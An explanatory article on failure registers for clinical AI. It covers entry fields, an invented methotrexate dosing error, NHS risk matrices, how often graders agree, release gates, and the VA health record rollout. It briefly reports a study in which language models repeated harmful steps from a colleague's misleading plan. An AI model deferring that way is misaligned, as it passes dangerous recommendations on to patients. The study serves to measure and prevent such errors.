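# Failure registers in clinical AI assurance: tracking unresolved high-severity errors and deciding when they block deployment

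## What a failure register records and how an entry moves through it

Clinical AI assurance is the work of gathering and weighing evidence that an AI system is safe enough for use in patient care. Manufacturers share this work with deployers, the hospitals, practices and other care organisations that use the systems. A failure register is one of the working documents of assurance. It is an up-to-date list of the failures that testers have observed in a system, with the severity, status, owner and evidence for each. Each entry must describe its failure well enough for somebody else to run the same test again.

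No standard appears to use the term "failure register". The practice borrows from health software hazard logs, software makers' lists of known defects, and test teams' findings trackers. There is little direct evidence from clinical AI, so much of what people know about such lists comes from ordinary health software or other industries.

### Why single failures need a list

Most evaluations of clinical AI end in a summary score, such as the share of cases that a model gets right, which doesn't show which cases went wrong. If a tool copies 1,000 prescriptions into patients' records and gets 998 right, its accuracy is 99.8% whether the two errors are misspelt vitamins or one of them changes a rheumatoid arthritis patient's methotrexate from a weekly dose to a daily one, which can be fatal.

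Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that a model can perform acceptably across a benchmark and still fail in particular clinical contexts. In an illustrative case very close to this one, they gave Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose language model, the notes of a 54-year-old woman whose outside records listed 10 mg of oral methotrexate with no frequency. She wanted a refill of 10 mg daily, as printed on her pill bottle. The model recommended the daily refill with routine monitoring. If a clinician had acted on that recommendation, the possible harms included mucous membrane damage, low blood counts, liver injury, infection and death. One case cannot show how often the model makes this mistake, but an average score would hide mistakes of this kind.

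A score also tends to describe the model alone. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the plan for a study of software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a likely cardiac arrest. In an earlier Danish study of past calls, the software recognised arrests faster than human operators and was better at distinguishing them from other calls. It again outperformed the operators in a later prospective Danish trial, but operators who had its help did not improve significantly, and nobody established why. A failure register does not solve this problem, but its entries can record who was using the output and for what.

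The closest published thing to a failure register in clinical AI is the "failure atlas" in *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026). It holds 44 synthetic cases, each with a prompt, an output, a clinician's description of what went wrong and a severity rating from 1 to 5. Ozkan was the only reviewer. Twenty-three cases are rated 5 and none is rated below 3, so the atlas is a collection of dangerous errors and can't be used to estimate an error rate. Failure registers have the same limit because they have no denominator, and a long one may mean only that the testers looked hard. A register also needs an owner and a status for each case, which the atlas lacks.

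### Neighbouring lists, the hazard log and the safety case

Health software teams keep several lists that are easy to confuse with a failure register. The table compares them and shows how the methotrexate error might appear in each.

| List | What goes on it | The methotrexate error on that list |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Anything that might go wrong for a project or an organisation, money and reputation included | Drafting tool may produce unsafe medication lists; rollout may slip |
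| Hazard log | Ways the system could harm patients, possible as well as observed, with the controls for each | Wrong dose frequency on a list; patient takes an overdose; a pharmacist checks high-risk drugs |
| Software anomaly list | Defects that the manufacturer knows about when it releases a version | This version sometimes writes weekly methotrexate as daily; reasons for releasing it anyway |
| Failure register | Failures that testers observed in a named version | Test letter 117: "once weekly" in the letter, "once daily" in the draft, 6 runs out of 20 |

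Manufacturers of device software know the anomaly list best from their submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration. The hazard log is most developed in England, where the health service has two standards for clinical risk in health IT. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 binds manufacturers and DCB0160 binds the care organisations that deploy their products. Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says that deployers check a manufacturer's compliance before they use its technology. Products that are medical devices also fall under ISO 14971, an international standard. This standard has its own document, the risk management file, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains.

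DCB0129 requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given task. Sujan and colleagues trace the idea to the nuclear industry, from which it spread in the United Kingdom to petrochemicals, the military and the railways. They compare a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper because it explains why the evidence should give confidence, and by the same comparison a failure register belongs in the results section.

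A product can have open hazards but no outstanding test failures, as iPlato's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2025) shows. The report covers messaging, triage and appointment software for English general practices, which is ordinary health software and not clinical AI. Its hazard log gives each hazard a probability, severity and risk class before controls, and again after them to describe the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The report lists 77 hazards, 12 of them medium risk, and marks every one "open". A few pages later, under a separate heading for test issues, iPlato reports none outstanding. The two statements are consistent because a hazard such as "Patient reply not received or delayed" exists for as long as patients send replies, whereas a test failure can be resolved.

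An empty list of test failures can mean either that no failures are outstanding or that nobody has looked for any. Under its heading for test issues, the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* explains that no system has yet implemented the model, so nobody has been able to test it in use.

The closest thing to an official description of how an entry moves through a register is a note on hazard logs in NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026), a standard for suppliers who want a place in the health service's buying catalogue. It requires the log to show each hazard's lifecycle, from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps so that a reviewer can follow the updates. The requirement took effect in this form on 20 July 2026. The edition in force a year earlier, NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2025), asked for a hazard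 log but did not include the note. The sequence ends in monitoring and has no closure step, which suits hazards better than failures. The underlying standards were also not written for AI, and NHS England concedes in its review that they do not adequately address AI's risks. Its consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the notice on NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the standard for deployers.

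### The fields of an entry

An entry begins with an identifier and the system's version and configuration. For configuration, Mui and colleagues list the release date, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request), the template, the settings, the guardrails and any local changes active at the time. These details matter because two hospitals can run the same model under different instructions and get different failures. If any of them are missing, Mui and colleagues would have reviewers record the gap itself as a weakness. Their scheme is for tools already in use, where a clinician reports the event and an investigator adds the technical details later. Someone testing a system before deployment should have both the event and the technical details from the start.

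The entry then records the input, the output and the expected safe output. Deciding on the expected safe output takes clinical judgement, because the safe response to an ambiguous record may be a question, a referral to a colleague or a refusal. Without an expected output, the entry describes a problem that nobody can test for.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if the failure reached a patient, regardless of how often it happens. A high-severity failure could plausibly cause death or serious harm, though scales define the threshold differently. The register records how often the failure recurred in a separate field. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, so a count, such as 6 out of 20 runs, is much more informative than a ticked box marked "reproducible".

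The recorded cause is best labelled "suspected" because reviewers may disagree about it. Mui and colleagues classify each case by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action, and two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications across five cases. But the cases were illustrations from the paper, and the raters' initials match those of two of its authors. Independent reviewers reading messier reports would probably agree less.

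The remaining fields record how the failure is managed. A control prevents the failure from reaching a patient or makes that less likely. A workaround is a control that changes how people use the system to avoid the failure without removing it. The consultancy Safehand, in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 5* (2025), considers the safety case report poorly suited to newly found problems and proposes a short notice to customers with the nature of the problem, the possible effect on patients, any workaround, the assessed risk and the planned repair with its dates. A well-kept entry could supply most of this information. The owner is the person responsible for seeing that the repair is completed. Status is open (not yet resolved), closed (shown by evidence to be resolved) or deferred (knowingly left for later, with a recorded reason). The last field holds the evidence for closure,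 and a careful team writes down what would count as evidence before it sees the results.

### From discovery to closure

Reliability engineers worked out these steps well before anyone applied them to language models. Standards.ie dates the US military standard for them, *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action System* (1985), to July 1985. The handbook that replaced it ten years later, the Department of Defense's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken*, is meant to give managers visibility and control of failures in hardware and associated software, so that corrective action keeps them from recurring. SAI Global lists the same handbook by its number, *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995), and shows chapters on reporting, analysis, verification, corrective action and close-out, and a Failure Review Board. Engineers call this process a closed loop, meaning that a report stays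 in the system until someone has dealt with it.

In a clinical AI register, the loop starts when a tester finds an output that departs from the safe one. The tester then tries to reproduce it on the same version and configuration, but unlike a crack in an engineered part, the error may not be there on the next check. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, a 2025 paper on a method called MedMistake, reports that replicating a specific mistake in other models is not straightforward and often takes manual work. In MedMistake, one language model plays the patient and another the doctor, two more judge the conversation, and the pipeline then reduces each mistake to a single question with an answer. These questions suit a register because anyone can put them to the next version, although a short question may lose whatever in the long conversation provoked the error. A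 failure that does not repeat should stay on the register, because an error that occurs in one run out of fifty has about a two in three chance of not appearing in twenty more runs.

Clinicians then grade the severity, and whoever runs the register assigns an owner. The owner either has the failure fixed, which removes it from the system, or adds a control to contain it. Testers retest the case in the next evaluation round. A round is one complete test of a named version and configuration against a stated set of cases. The team then closes the entry, defers it or leaves it open. If the failure comes back, the team reopens the old entry to keep the failure's history in one place.

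### The methotrexate entry

The following example is invented. A manufacturer has built a tool that reads hospital letters and drafts a medication list, which a clinician in general practice then checks. The test set holds 400 synthetic letters, and 12 of them mention methotrexate. At the end of round 1 the entry stands like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F-014, the methotrexate entry |
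| Version and configuration | Version 2.3, system prompt 7, standard list template, dose checks off |
| Input | Letter 117, which lists six drugs: five daily ones, folic acid among them, and "methotrexate 10 mg once weekly, Mondays" |
| Output | "Methotrexate 10 mg once daily" |
| Expected safe output | "Methotrexate 10 mg once weekly, Mondays"; for a letter with no clear frequency, a request that the clinician confirm it |
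| Severity | High: a patient who took the drug daily could die |
| Recurrence | 6 of 20 runs of letter 117; 2 of the other 11 methotrexate letters, on one run each |
| Suspected cause | The model carries "once daily" over from the neighbouring lines |
| Control | None beyond the clinician's ordinary check |
| Owner | The manufacturer's medication safety lead |
| Status | Open |
| Evidence for closure | None yet. Required: no weekly dose written as daily in 20 runs of each of the 12 letters |

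The manufacturer rewrites the system prompt for version 2.4 so that the model must copy each frequency from the drug's own line. In round 2, the testers run each of the 12 letters 20 times. All 240 drafts have the right frequency, and the team attaches the test record and closes the entry.

Version 2.5 has a newer underlying model and is better overall, with the share of the 400 letters that get a fully correct list rising from 96% to 98%. But when the testers run the methotrexate letters again in round 3, the weekly dose appears as daily in 3 of the 240 drafts, including one from letter 117. This is a new failure, a case that the previous version handled correctly and the current version gets wrong, even though the register already has an entry for it. The team reopens F-014. The owner proposes a fixed rule outside the model, a kind of control that Mui and colleagues also recommend. The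 rule would hold back any list with daily methotrexate until a pharmacist has confirmed it. Nobody has tested it yet, and a group of practices expects to go live in a week.

### When must an open entry stop deployment?

Many organisations would use a release gate, a rule fixed in advance that a version must meet before anyone deploys it. They may also allow a waiver, a recorded decision to deploy a version that has not met the gate. There is no agreement on what the gate should require when a high-severity entry is still open. NHS England issues a Clinical Authority to Release once a supplier has passed the other assessments and a reviewer has signed off its safety documents, but its conditions include no rule about open entries. When iPlato cannot reduce a hazard to a tolerable level, it either withholds the function until it can or, if "the use case makes release desirable", releases it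 and warns the practices that use it.

Some people would hold version 2.5 back because a known error that could kill a patient remains unfixed and the proposed rule is not yet in place. Others would release it once the rule works and someone has signed for the residual risk, because practices that wait will keep copying medication lists by hand and making errors that no register records. A third group would give the single entry less weight and ask whether 3 wrong drafts in 240, alongside a general gain in accuracy, falls within a limit that everyone agreed on before the test.

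## Grading errors by severity

A release gate that blocks on open high-severity failures works only if someone has decided which failures are high-severity. If two clinicians would grade the methotrexate entry differently, whether version 2.5 is released depends on which of them grades it. Grades may soon also affect how many requirements a product must meet. NHS England's consultation asked whether lower-risk products should face fewer of the requirements in DCB0129 and DCB0160, and the idea had wide support in its focus groups.

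Researchers studying clinical language models have paid little attention to grading harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the harm the model's errors might do to patients.

### The NHS matrix

Teams that follow the two English standards can grade each hazard on a five-by-five matrix. *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019), a safety report on standard headings for referral letters, prints the matrix with its definitions, and the NHS's *Core Information Standard* has the same matrix. The team picks a row for likelihood and a column for consequence (the matrix's term for severity), then reads off a risk level from 1 to 5.

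| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: certain or almost certain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High: not certain, but expected in most cases | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low: could occur, but usually will not | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low: negligible or nearly so | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The columns depend on how bad the harm is and on whether it affects one patient or several.

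| Consequence | If one patient is affected | If several patients are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | (no entry) | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury with no early recovery expected |
| Major | Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury with no early recovery expected | Severe injury with early recovery expected; severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery expected; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with no early recovery expected; significant psychological trauma |
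| Significant | Minor injury with no early recovery expected; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with early recovery expected; minor upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery expected; minor upset or inconvenience; anything negligible | (no entry) |

Level 1 is acceptable and needs no further action. Level 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit. Level 3 is undesirable, and a team may accept it only when further reduction is impractical. Levels 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the team must eliminate the risk or reduce it to an acceptable level. Their wording is identical, so the difference between them does not affect what a team may do.

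Under these rules, a failure that could kill one patient is "major", and a major failure of very low likelihood is rated level 2. A team can therefore tolerate a potentially fatal error if it believes the error is rare enough. A harm also moves up one column when it affects more than one person. This rule is hard to apply to software, which can repeat a mistake for every patient whose record triggers it. Graders may choose different columns for the same failure depending on whether they consider a single letter or a year's letters.

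An unacceptable level also doesn't stop a project by itself. The referral report assigns nine hazards to the organisations that will build and install the systems, and six of them are rated level 4 or 5. One of the level 5 hazards is that clinicians may record allergies under codes that prescribing software cannot use. The project treated all nine as outside its scope, which is reasonable for a set of headings, but it means a "mandatory" duty to remove a risk can pass to somebody else along with the risk.

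### Why severity and likelihood need separate fields

Seven of the 25 cells in the matrix give level 3, including those for a near-certain inconvenience to one patient and a very unlikely failure that kills several. The referral report gives only the final level for each residual risk and leaves the details to a separate log, so its readers cannot tell these two kinds of risk apart.

A failure register should record severity and likelihood in separate fields because they change for different reasons and rest on different evidence. A new system prompt can change overnight how often a daily methotrexate error appears, but it does not make the dose any less dangerous. The severity grade depends mostly on pharmacology, while the likelihood grade depends on test results and guesses about how people will use the tool.

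Those guesses can matter more than the test result. In the invented example, version 2.5 got the frequency wrong in 3 of 240 drafts from methotrexate letters, or 1.25%, which sounds like "low". But only 12 of the 400 test letters mention methotrexate, so the rate across all letters is about 1 in 2,700, which sounds like "very low". If the practices handle 40,000 letters a year with the same mix, they would expect about 15 wrong drafts a year, and somebody could fairly rate that likelihood "very high". For the death of one patient, these three ratings give levels 3, 2 and 5.

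In a footnote to its nonbinding guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the US FDA notes that the probability of a software failure is often hard to estimate, and that an unrealistically low estimate can lead a manufacturer to choose the wrong controls. FDA suggests that in some instances it may be prudent to set the probability of the failure itself to 1 and concentrate on which failures could lead to a hazardous situation.

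The advice makes sense for conventional software, where a defect tends to appear every time the right conditions arise and nobody knows how often that will happen. Language models are a partial exception because testers can rerun a case and count the failures. But those counts come from the testers' own letters, and a practice with many rheumatology patients will see a different mix of letters.

Setting the failure's probability to 1 does not make harm certain, because the clinician, the pharmacist or the patient may still catch a wrong draft. If a team treated harm as certain, every major failure would be rated level 5 and every minor one level 3, so the matrix would measure only severity. FDA is similarly cautious when it decides how much documentation a manufacturer should submit. It recommends the fuller set if a flaw could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, assessed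 before any controls are in place. It counts a risk as "probable" unless it is purely hypothetical, and defines serious injury as an injury or illness that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

### Can a matrix rank risks wrongly?

The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. The NHS matrix doesn't define its likelihood terms numerically, so this example assumes that "very low" means an annual chance below 1%, "low" means 1% to 10% and "medium" means 10% to 50%.

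Failure A would kill two patients and has a 1.5% chance of happening this year. Its severity is catastrophic and its likelihood is low, so it gets level 4. Failure B would kill one patient and has a 40% chance. Its severity is major and its likelihood is medium, so it gets level 3. The team must remove A but may be allowed to accept B, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.03 for A and 0.4 for B, about 13 times as many. Failures at the same level can differ even more. If the chance of A were 0.1%, it would also get level 3, with one two-hundredth of B's expected deaths.

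Some people would weigh a double death more heavily than two single ones, though hardly by enough to reverse a factor of 13.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when severe events are rarer than mild ones, and that their rankings can then be worse than random. Clinical AI errors may well follow this pattern. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models difficult published cases along with a colleague's misleading plan. Clinicians had graded the harmful steps in each plan as mild, moderate, severe or death, using a World Health Organization framework. In 14 of the 21 model configurations, the model repeated harmful steps less often as severity rose. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 59.3% of the mild steps and 25.9% of those that could cause death.

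Defenders of the matrix usually say that it structures discussion. To fill it in, a pharmacist, an engineer and a doctor must name the harm and explain how it would come about, which leaves a record that others can challenge. Few teams could calculate expected deaths anyway. The three general practitioners who attended the 90-minute online workshop on the referral hazards would have had to guess if asked for percentages.

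This is a good reason to have the conversation, but a release gate uses only the number the conversation produces. A gate based on the severity column alone avoids Cox's reversal but ignores how often the failure occurs, so the release decision has to account for frequency elsewhere.

### Grading the methotrexate entry on other scales

Hospitals often grade medication errors on the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, a US body known as NCC MERP. It has nine categories:

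- A covers circumstances that could cause an error.
- B is an error that did not reach the patient.
- C and D are errors that reached the patient without harm, D being those that called for monitoring or for treatment to prevent harm.
- E and F are errors that may have contributed to temporary harm, F being those that led to a hospital stay or a longer one.
- G is permanent harm, H an intervention to keep the patient alive, and I death.

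The index classifies incidents that have already happened, so the category depends partly on luck. The same wrong prescription is category B if a pharmacist spots it and category I if the patient dies.

Studies of language models often use only two grades, major and minor. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) treats an error as clinically significant if it changes the patient's diagnosis or management. It borrows this approach from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The stated reason is that harm is hard to judge without a full patient history. This definition is easy to apply, but it includes errors with effects far less serious than death or serious harm, such as an unnecessary blood test. A gate that blocked every "major" error under this definition would be much stricter than one that blocked only high-severity failures.

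The table shows the methotrexate error graded on all three scales. Likelihood is the rate per methotrexate letter, except where the grader expects the clinician to intervene.

| What the grader assumes | NHS matrix | NCC MERP | Major or minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices, and one patient dies | Major, low likelihood: level 3 | I | Major |
| The clinician catches nearly every wrong draft | Major, very low likelihood: level 2 | B for each one caught | Major |
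| Nobody notices, and patients at several practices die | Catastrophic, low likelihood: level 4 | I for each death | Major |

On the NHS matrix, the same failure can be tolerable, undesirable or unacceptable, depending on its likelihood. The clinician's check changes only that likelihood, and the consequence remains major. On the NCC MERP index, the check changes the category from I to B. Strictly, a test on synthetic letters involves no patient, so the entry would be an A, the lowest category. A register that used this index for its severity field would place a lethal failure near the bottom because somebody is expected to notice it. The WHO tiers suit a register better because clinicians can use them to grade the harm an output could do.

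Users of the NHS matrix also disagree about where to count the clinician's check. NHS England's hazard log template has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret these terms in many different ways, and that the question comes up on every one of the 25 or more courses Safehand runs each year. One team could treat the check as part of normal practice and start the methotrexate entry at level 2, while another could leave it out and start at level 3. It is safer to grade severity as though nobody will catch the error and to list the check as a control, because then somebody has to show that the check works.

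### How often clinicians agree

*When Rubrics Fail* provides the most direct evidence. It inserted errors of 13 types into examples from HealthBench, a test set for language models in health, and had 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist) judge 117 of the results. Two reviewers judged each example independently, and they agreed on whether the error would change diagnosis or management in 81 cases (69.2%).

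That figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of their reviews, and two people who answered at random at that rate would agree about 68% of the time. The published percentages imply that both reviewers said yes in 76 cases, both said no in 5, and they disagreed in the other 36. This gives a kappa of about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every case belongs in the same category, and the researchers had chosen these errors to be harmful, so a more varied set might give a better result. Still, when one reviewer thought an error was harmless, the other usually did not.

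Most of the disagreement in *When Rubrics Fail* concerned four types of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and excessive urgency. Agreement rises to 84% without them, but removing the categories with the most disagreement is bound to raise it. Reviewers agreed strongly that dosage errors could change care, which is encouraging for the methotrexate entry, but the sample had only nine examples of each type.

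*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure, 95.5% concordance among experts on actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. Its benchmark uses real questions that doctors sent to specialists, and 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings to 4,249 possible actions, an average of three per action. The rating scale combines the appropriateness of an action with the WHO harm levels. It covers the harm of leaving out a necessary step as well as the harm of taking a wrong one, which matters because omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the models tested. But Wu and colleagues counted ratings as concordant if they lay within two points of each other, and two points can separate a failure that blocks release from one that does not. The result therefore shows that specialists rarely hold opposite views on whether an action is appropriate,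 but it does not show that they agree on which failures are severe enough to block release.

Some teams now use language models as graders. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, compared the consensus grades of two models with those of one clinician, who had not seen the models' grades. The clinician and the models graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. They agreed on 14 and differed by one grade on the other six. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.63 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.86).

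A single grade can change a release decision. The clinician moved four of the seven facts that the models graded critical down to supporting, which would have removed more than half of the grounds for blocking release at a gate that blocks on critical failures. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in the notes of three AI scribes already in use, relies on the same 20-fact check and so adds no independent evidence. It discloses that the clinician was an author of the paper and had written the grading rules. It also warns that its other checks give conflicting results on whether the models grade too harshly or too leniently.

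Clinicians may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists scored chest X-ray reports as acceptable, having insignificant errors or having critical errors, and their agreement was moderate. They corrected 369 sentences in AI-generated reports, but only 74 of these (20%) were corrected by more than one radiologist. Reporting style explains some of this, and the radiologists also corrected reports written by humans. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), pairs of physicians rated 1,387 real visits. They matched on 66% to 78% of their quality ratings, but their agreement scores for errors were only 0.22 to 0.29.

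Hospitals faced the same difficulty long before language models. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process could go wrong and scores each for severity, frequency and the chance of detecting it in time. Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two hospital teams to analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and reported in 2009 that fewer than a fifth of the failures appeared on both lists.

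### Making grades more consistent

A team can start by writing anchors, which are real or invented examples of failures that belong in each grade. The anchor for high severity might be a weekly methotrexate dose written as daily, even if a pharmacist normally checks the list. Anchors are most useful for the kinds of error that divided the reviewers in *When Rubrics Fail*, such as an invented reference that supports a correct recommendation. The rise to 84% there suggests that much of the disagreement came from a criterion that did not fit certain errors. Nobody seems to have tested whether anchors would help clinicians agree when they grade AI errors.

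Two clinicians should then grade each entry without seeing each other's answer. They should not know the release date either, since a deadline gives people a reason to choose the lower grade. At least one of them should come from outside the team that wrote the scale, a condition the 20-fact check did not meet. When the two disagree, a third clinician decides the final grade. The register keeps both original grades alongside it, because the final grade alone would hide the disagreement.

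The team also needs a rule for which grade applies when graders disagree and the adjudicator has not yet decided. This choice can matter more than any of the others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* used the lower grade when its two AI graders disagreed. That is cautious in a study that counts serious errors, because it avoids overstating the total, but in a release gate it lets one lenient grader lift a block. Among the 117 examples in *When Rubrics Fail*, 65% of the errors would count as clinically significant using the lower grade, and 96% using the higher.

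When graders disagree about an error's severity, a register that can block deployment should use the higher grade until an adjudicator resolves the disagreement. This lets one over-cautious grader delay a release, so the adjudicator needs a deadline of a day or two. FDA recommends that manufacturers write down what risk they will accept before they evaluate any. The rule for handling disagreements belongs in the same document, because a team that already knows which entry is in dispute can work out which rule would let the version through.

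## The case for blocking release while a high-severity failure is open

People who would hold back version 2.5 of the invented medication tool point to the three drafts from round 3 in which testers saw a weekly dose written as daily, a potentially fatal error. Before that round, this was one of many things that might go wrong in the new version, and a team could argue about whether it ever would. Nobody knows how often the error will occur in real practices or how many patients would take the drug as written, but the team now knows that the version it is about to release can produce it.

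A manager who approves a release is more responsible for a failure they knew about than for one nobody had found. Most software is released with undiscovered faults, and it is hard to blame a manager for one of them if the testing was reasonable. An open entry in the register has a date, an owner and an example that anyone can run again, so the manager cannot later claim ignorance. A death from a known fault is no worse than a death from an unknown one, but the manager could have prevented the death from the known fault by delaying the release.

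Fixing the rule in advance guards against pressure to release. A week before go-live, the practices have trained their staff and rearranged their clinics, and the manufacturer may have a payment due. Everyone at the meeting has a reason to find the risk acceptable. When the same people wrote the rule months earlier, they didn't know which entry would be in dispute. A fixed rule will sometimes block a version that would have done more good than harm. Its supporters accept this because they expect judgements made under a deadline to err mostly towards release.

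Waiting can also do less harm than it seems. Version 2.4 got all 240 methotrexate drafts right, so the practices could go live with it, provided it has no other high-severity entry open. Its overall accuracy is two percentage points lower than version 2.5's. At 40,000 letters a year, using version 2.4 for two weeks while the team repairs 2.5 would mean about 31 more lists with some error in them, but would avoid an average of 0.6 lists with daily methotrexate. If the 31 errors are minor, waiting is worthwhile. Where there is no earlier version to use, staff go on copying lists by hand, and it is much harder to judge whether waiting is better.

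### The US veterans' health record

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which cares for about 9 million patients a year, applied a rule of this kind to health software that did not involve AI. In 2018 it signed a contract worth up to $10 billion with Cerner to replace a record system more than 30 years old. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, was due to switch in March 2020. VA postponed the switch to July to finish the training environment and the links to other systems, then paused because of the pandemic, and later settled on 24 October.

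The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the testing. VA called an error found in testing a "test finding", and GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2021) gives the definitions of the two highest grades. Critical and high-severity findings could both make the system fail, but a high-severity finding has an acceptable workaround. VA's test plan called for the programme to resolve both kinds before deployment. Testers could close a finding only after confirming that the repair worked and had introduced no new problem.

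The number of open critical findings peaked at 101 in January 2020. High-severity findings rose and fell as testing went on, from 116 in April to 532 in June. In late September, 17 critical and 361 high-severity findings were still open. (GAO's monthly series has slightly higher September figures, 21 and 403.)

GAO recommended that VA delay the launch until it had met two conditions. VA had to close every critical finding, and it had to close every high-severity finding or defer it with a workaround that users had approved. GAO briefed congressional staff on 22 October, two days before the launch. The system went live on schedule with no critical finding open. The 361 high-severity findings stood as follows:

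| State on 24 October 2020 | High-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Closed | 306 |
| Deferred, with a workaround that users had accepted | 47 |
| Related to functions planned for later deployments | 7 |
| Solution identified, but finding not yet closed | 1 |

On a strict reading, the last of the 55 open findings did not meet GAO's second condition, but GAO still concluded that VA had acted in line with its recommendation.

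VA closed 323 serious findings in about a month, which is some evidence that a rule can get repairs done before a deadline. VA's own test plan is a likelier cause than GAO's briefing, which came too late to explain most of the closures unless VA had heard the advice earlier. The written plan also made the programme much easier to audit than a promise to use good judgement would have been, because GAO only had to compare the number of open findings with what the plan allowed.

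In its January 2021 reply, VA asked GAO to replace "postpone deployment until" with a recommendation that VA plan to "adjudicate" findings before going live. A programme can adjudicate a finding by deciding not to fix it, so under VA's wording an unfixed finding would no longer have had to delay deployment. GAO refused, but its final wording was looser than its October advice, because GAO now asked VA to close or defer high-severity findings at new sites and no longer mentioned workarounds.

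According to GAO's status notes of December 2025, the four hospitals and clinics that switched in 2022 had no critical or high-severity findings at launch, nor did a joint military and veterans' centre in North Chicago that switched in 2024. GAO still rated its two recommendations as only partially addressed. Harris (2025) explained in testimony to Congress that month, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, that GAO wanted to see whether VA could repeat this result in the deployments planned for 2026. On 2 September 2026, Harris (2026) reported in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* that VA had deployed at multiple sites without critical or high-severity issues and that GAO had closed both recommendations as implemented.

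### Lost orders and the halt of 2023

On 28 October 2020, four days after the Spokane launch, a staff member reported that orders were going missing. The VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) traces the problem to a drop-down menu that let clinicians choose locations the system could not match to their orders for scans, blood tests or appointments. The system accepted the signed orders, gave no warning and sent them to an "unknown queue" that the clinicians had never heard of. More than 11,000 orders had gone there by June 2021.

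VA reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, of which they classed 2 as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a clinician had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. The patient later called a crisis line while holding a razor and planning to kill himself, and went into hospital.

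VA's deputy secretary disputed much of this account. He mainly blamed data entry errors, objected to counting radiology orders (about 77% of the total) and said that VA and Cerner had developed the queue together. The Inspector General rejected all three points and found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue before the launch. But every version of Cerner's record system includes an option to turn on the queue, and the term appears on a Cerner user forum as early as 2014.

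The simplest explanation for the clean list is that VA's testers did not know about the queue and so did not test for it. The grading scale may also have been a weakness. VA graded findings by whether the system could fail, and the queue was working as Cerner had designed it, so a tester who noticed one stray order might reasonably have graded it well below critical. VA OIG reports that when VA's health service assessed the queue's risk to patients in December 2021, it rated the risk "major severity", "frequently occurring" and "very difficult to detect". A release gate for clinical AI therefore needs grades based on harm to patients, because a wrong dose on a neatly formatted list does not look like a system failure either.

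The new system had problems beyond the queue. The VA Office of Inspector General testified in July 2022 that it had published five reports that year on the system's effects on patients and staff. In other testimony, quoted by TechNation, the office reported 1,134 patient safety events related to the system between October 2020 and May 2022. That figure comes without a comparison to the old system, so it doesn't show whether care became more dangerous overall.

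After the 2022 launches, VA delayed further launches because users had reported safety and reliability problems. In April 2023 it halted all of them except the one at North Chicago, because veterans and clinicians at all five existing sites were still saying the system did not meet expectations. All five sites had gone live with no open critical findings, and the last four had no open high-severity findings either.

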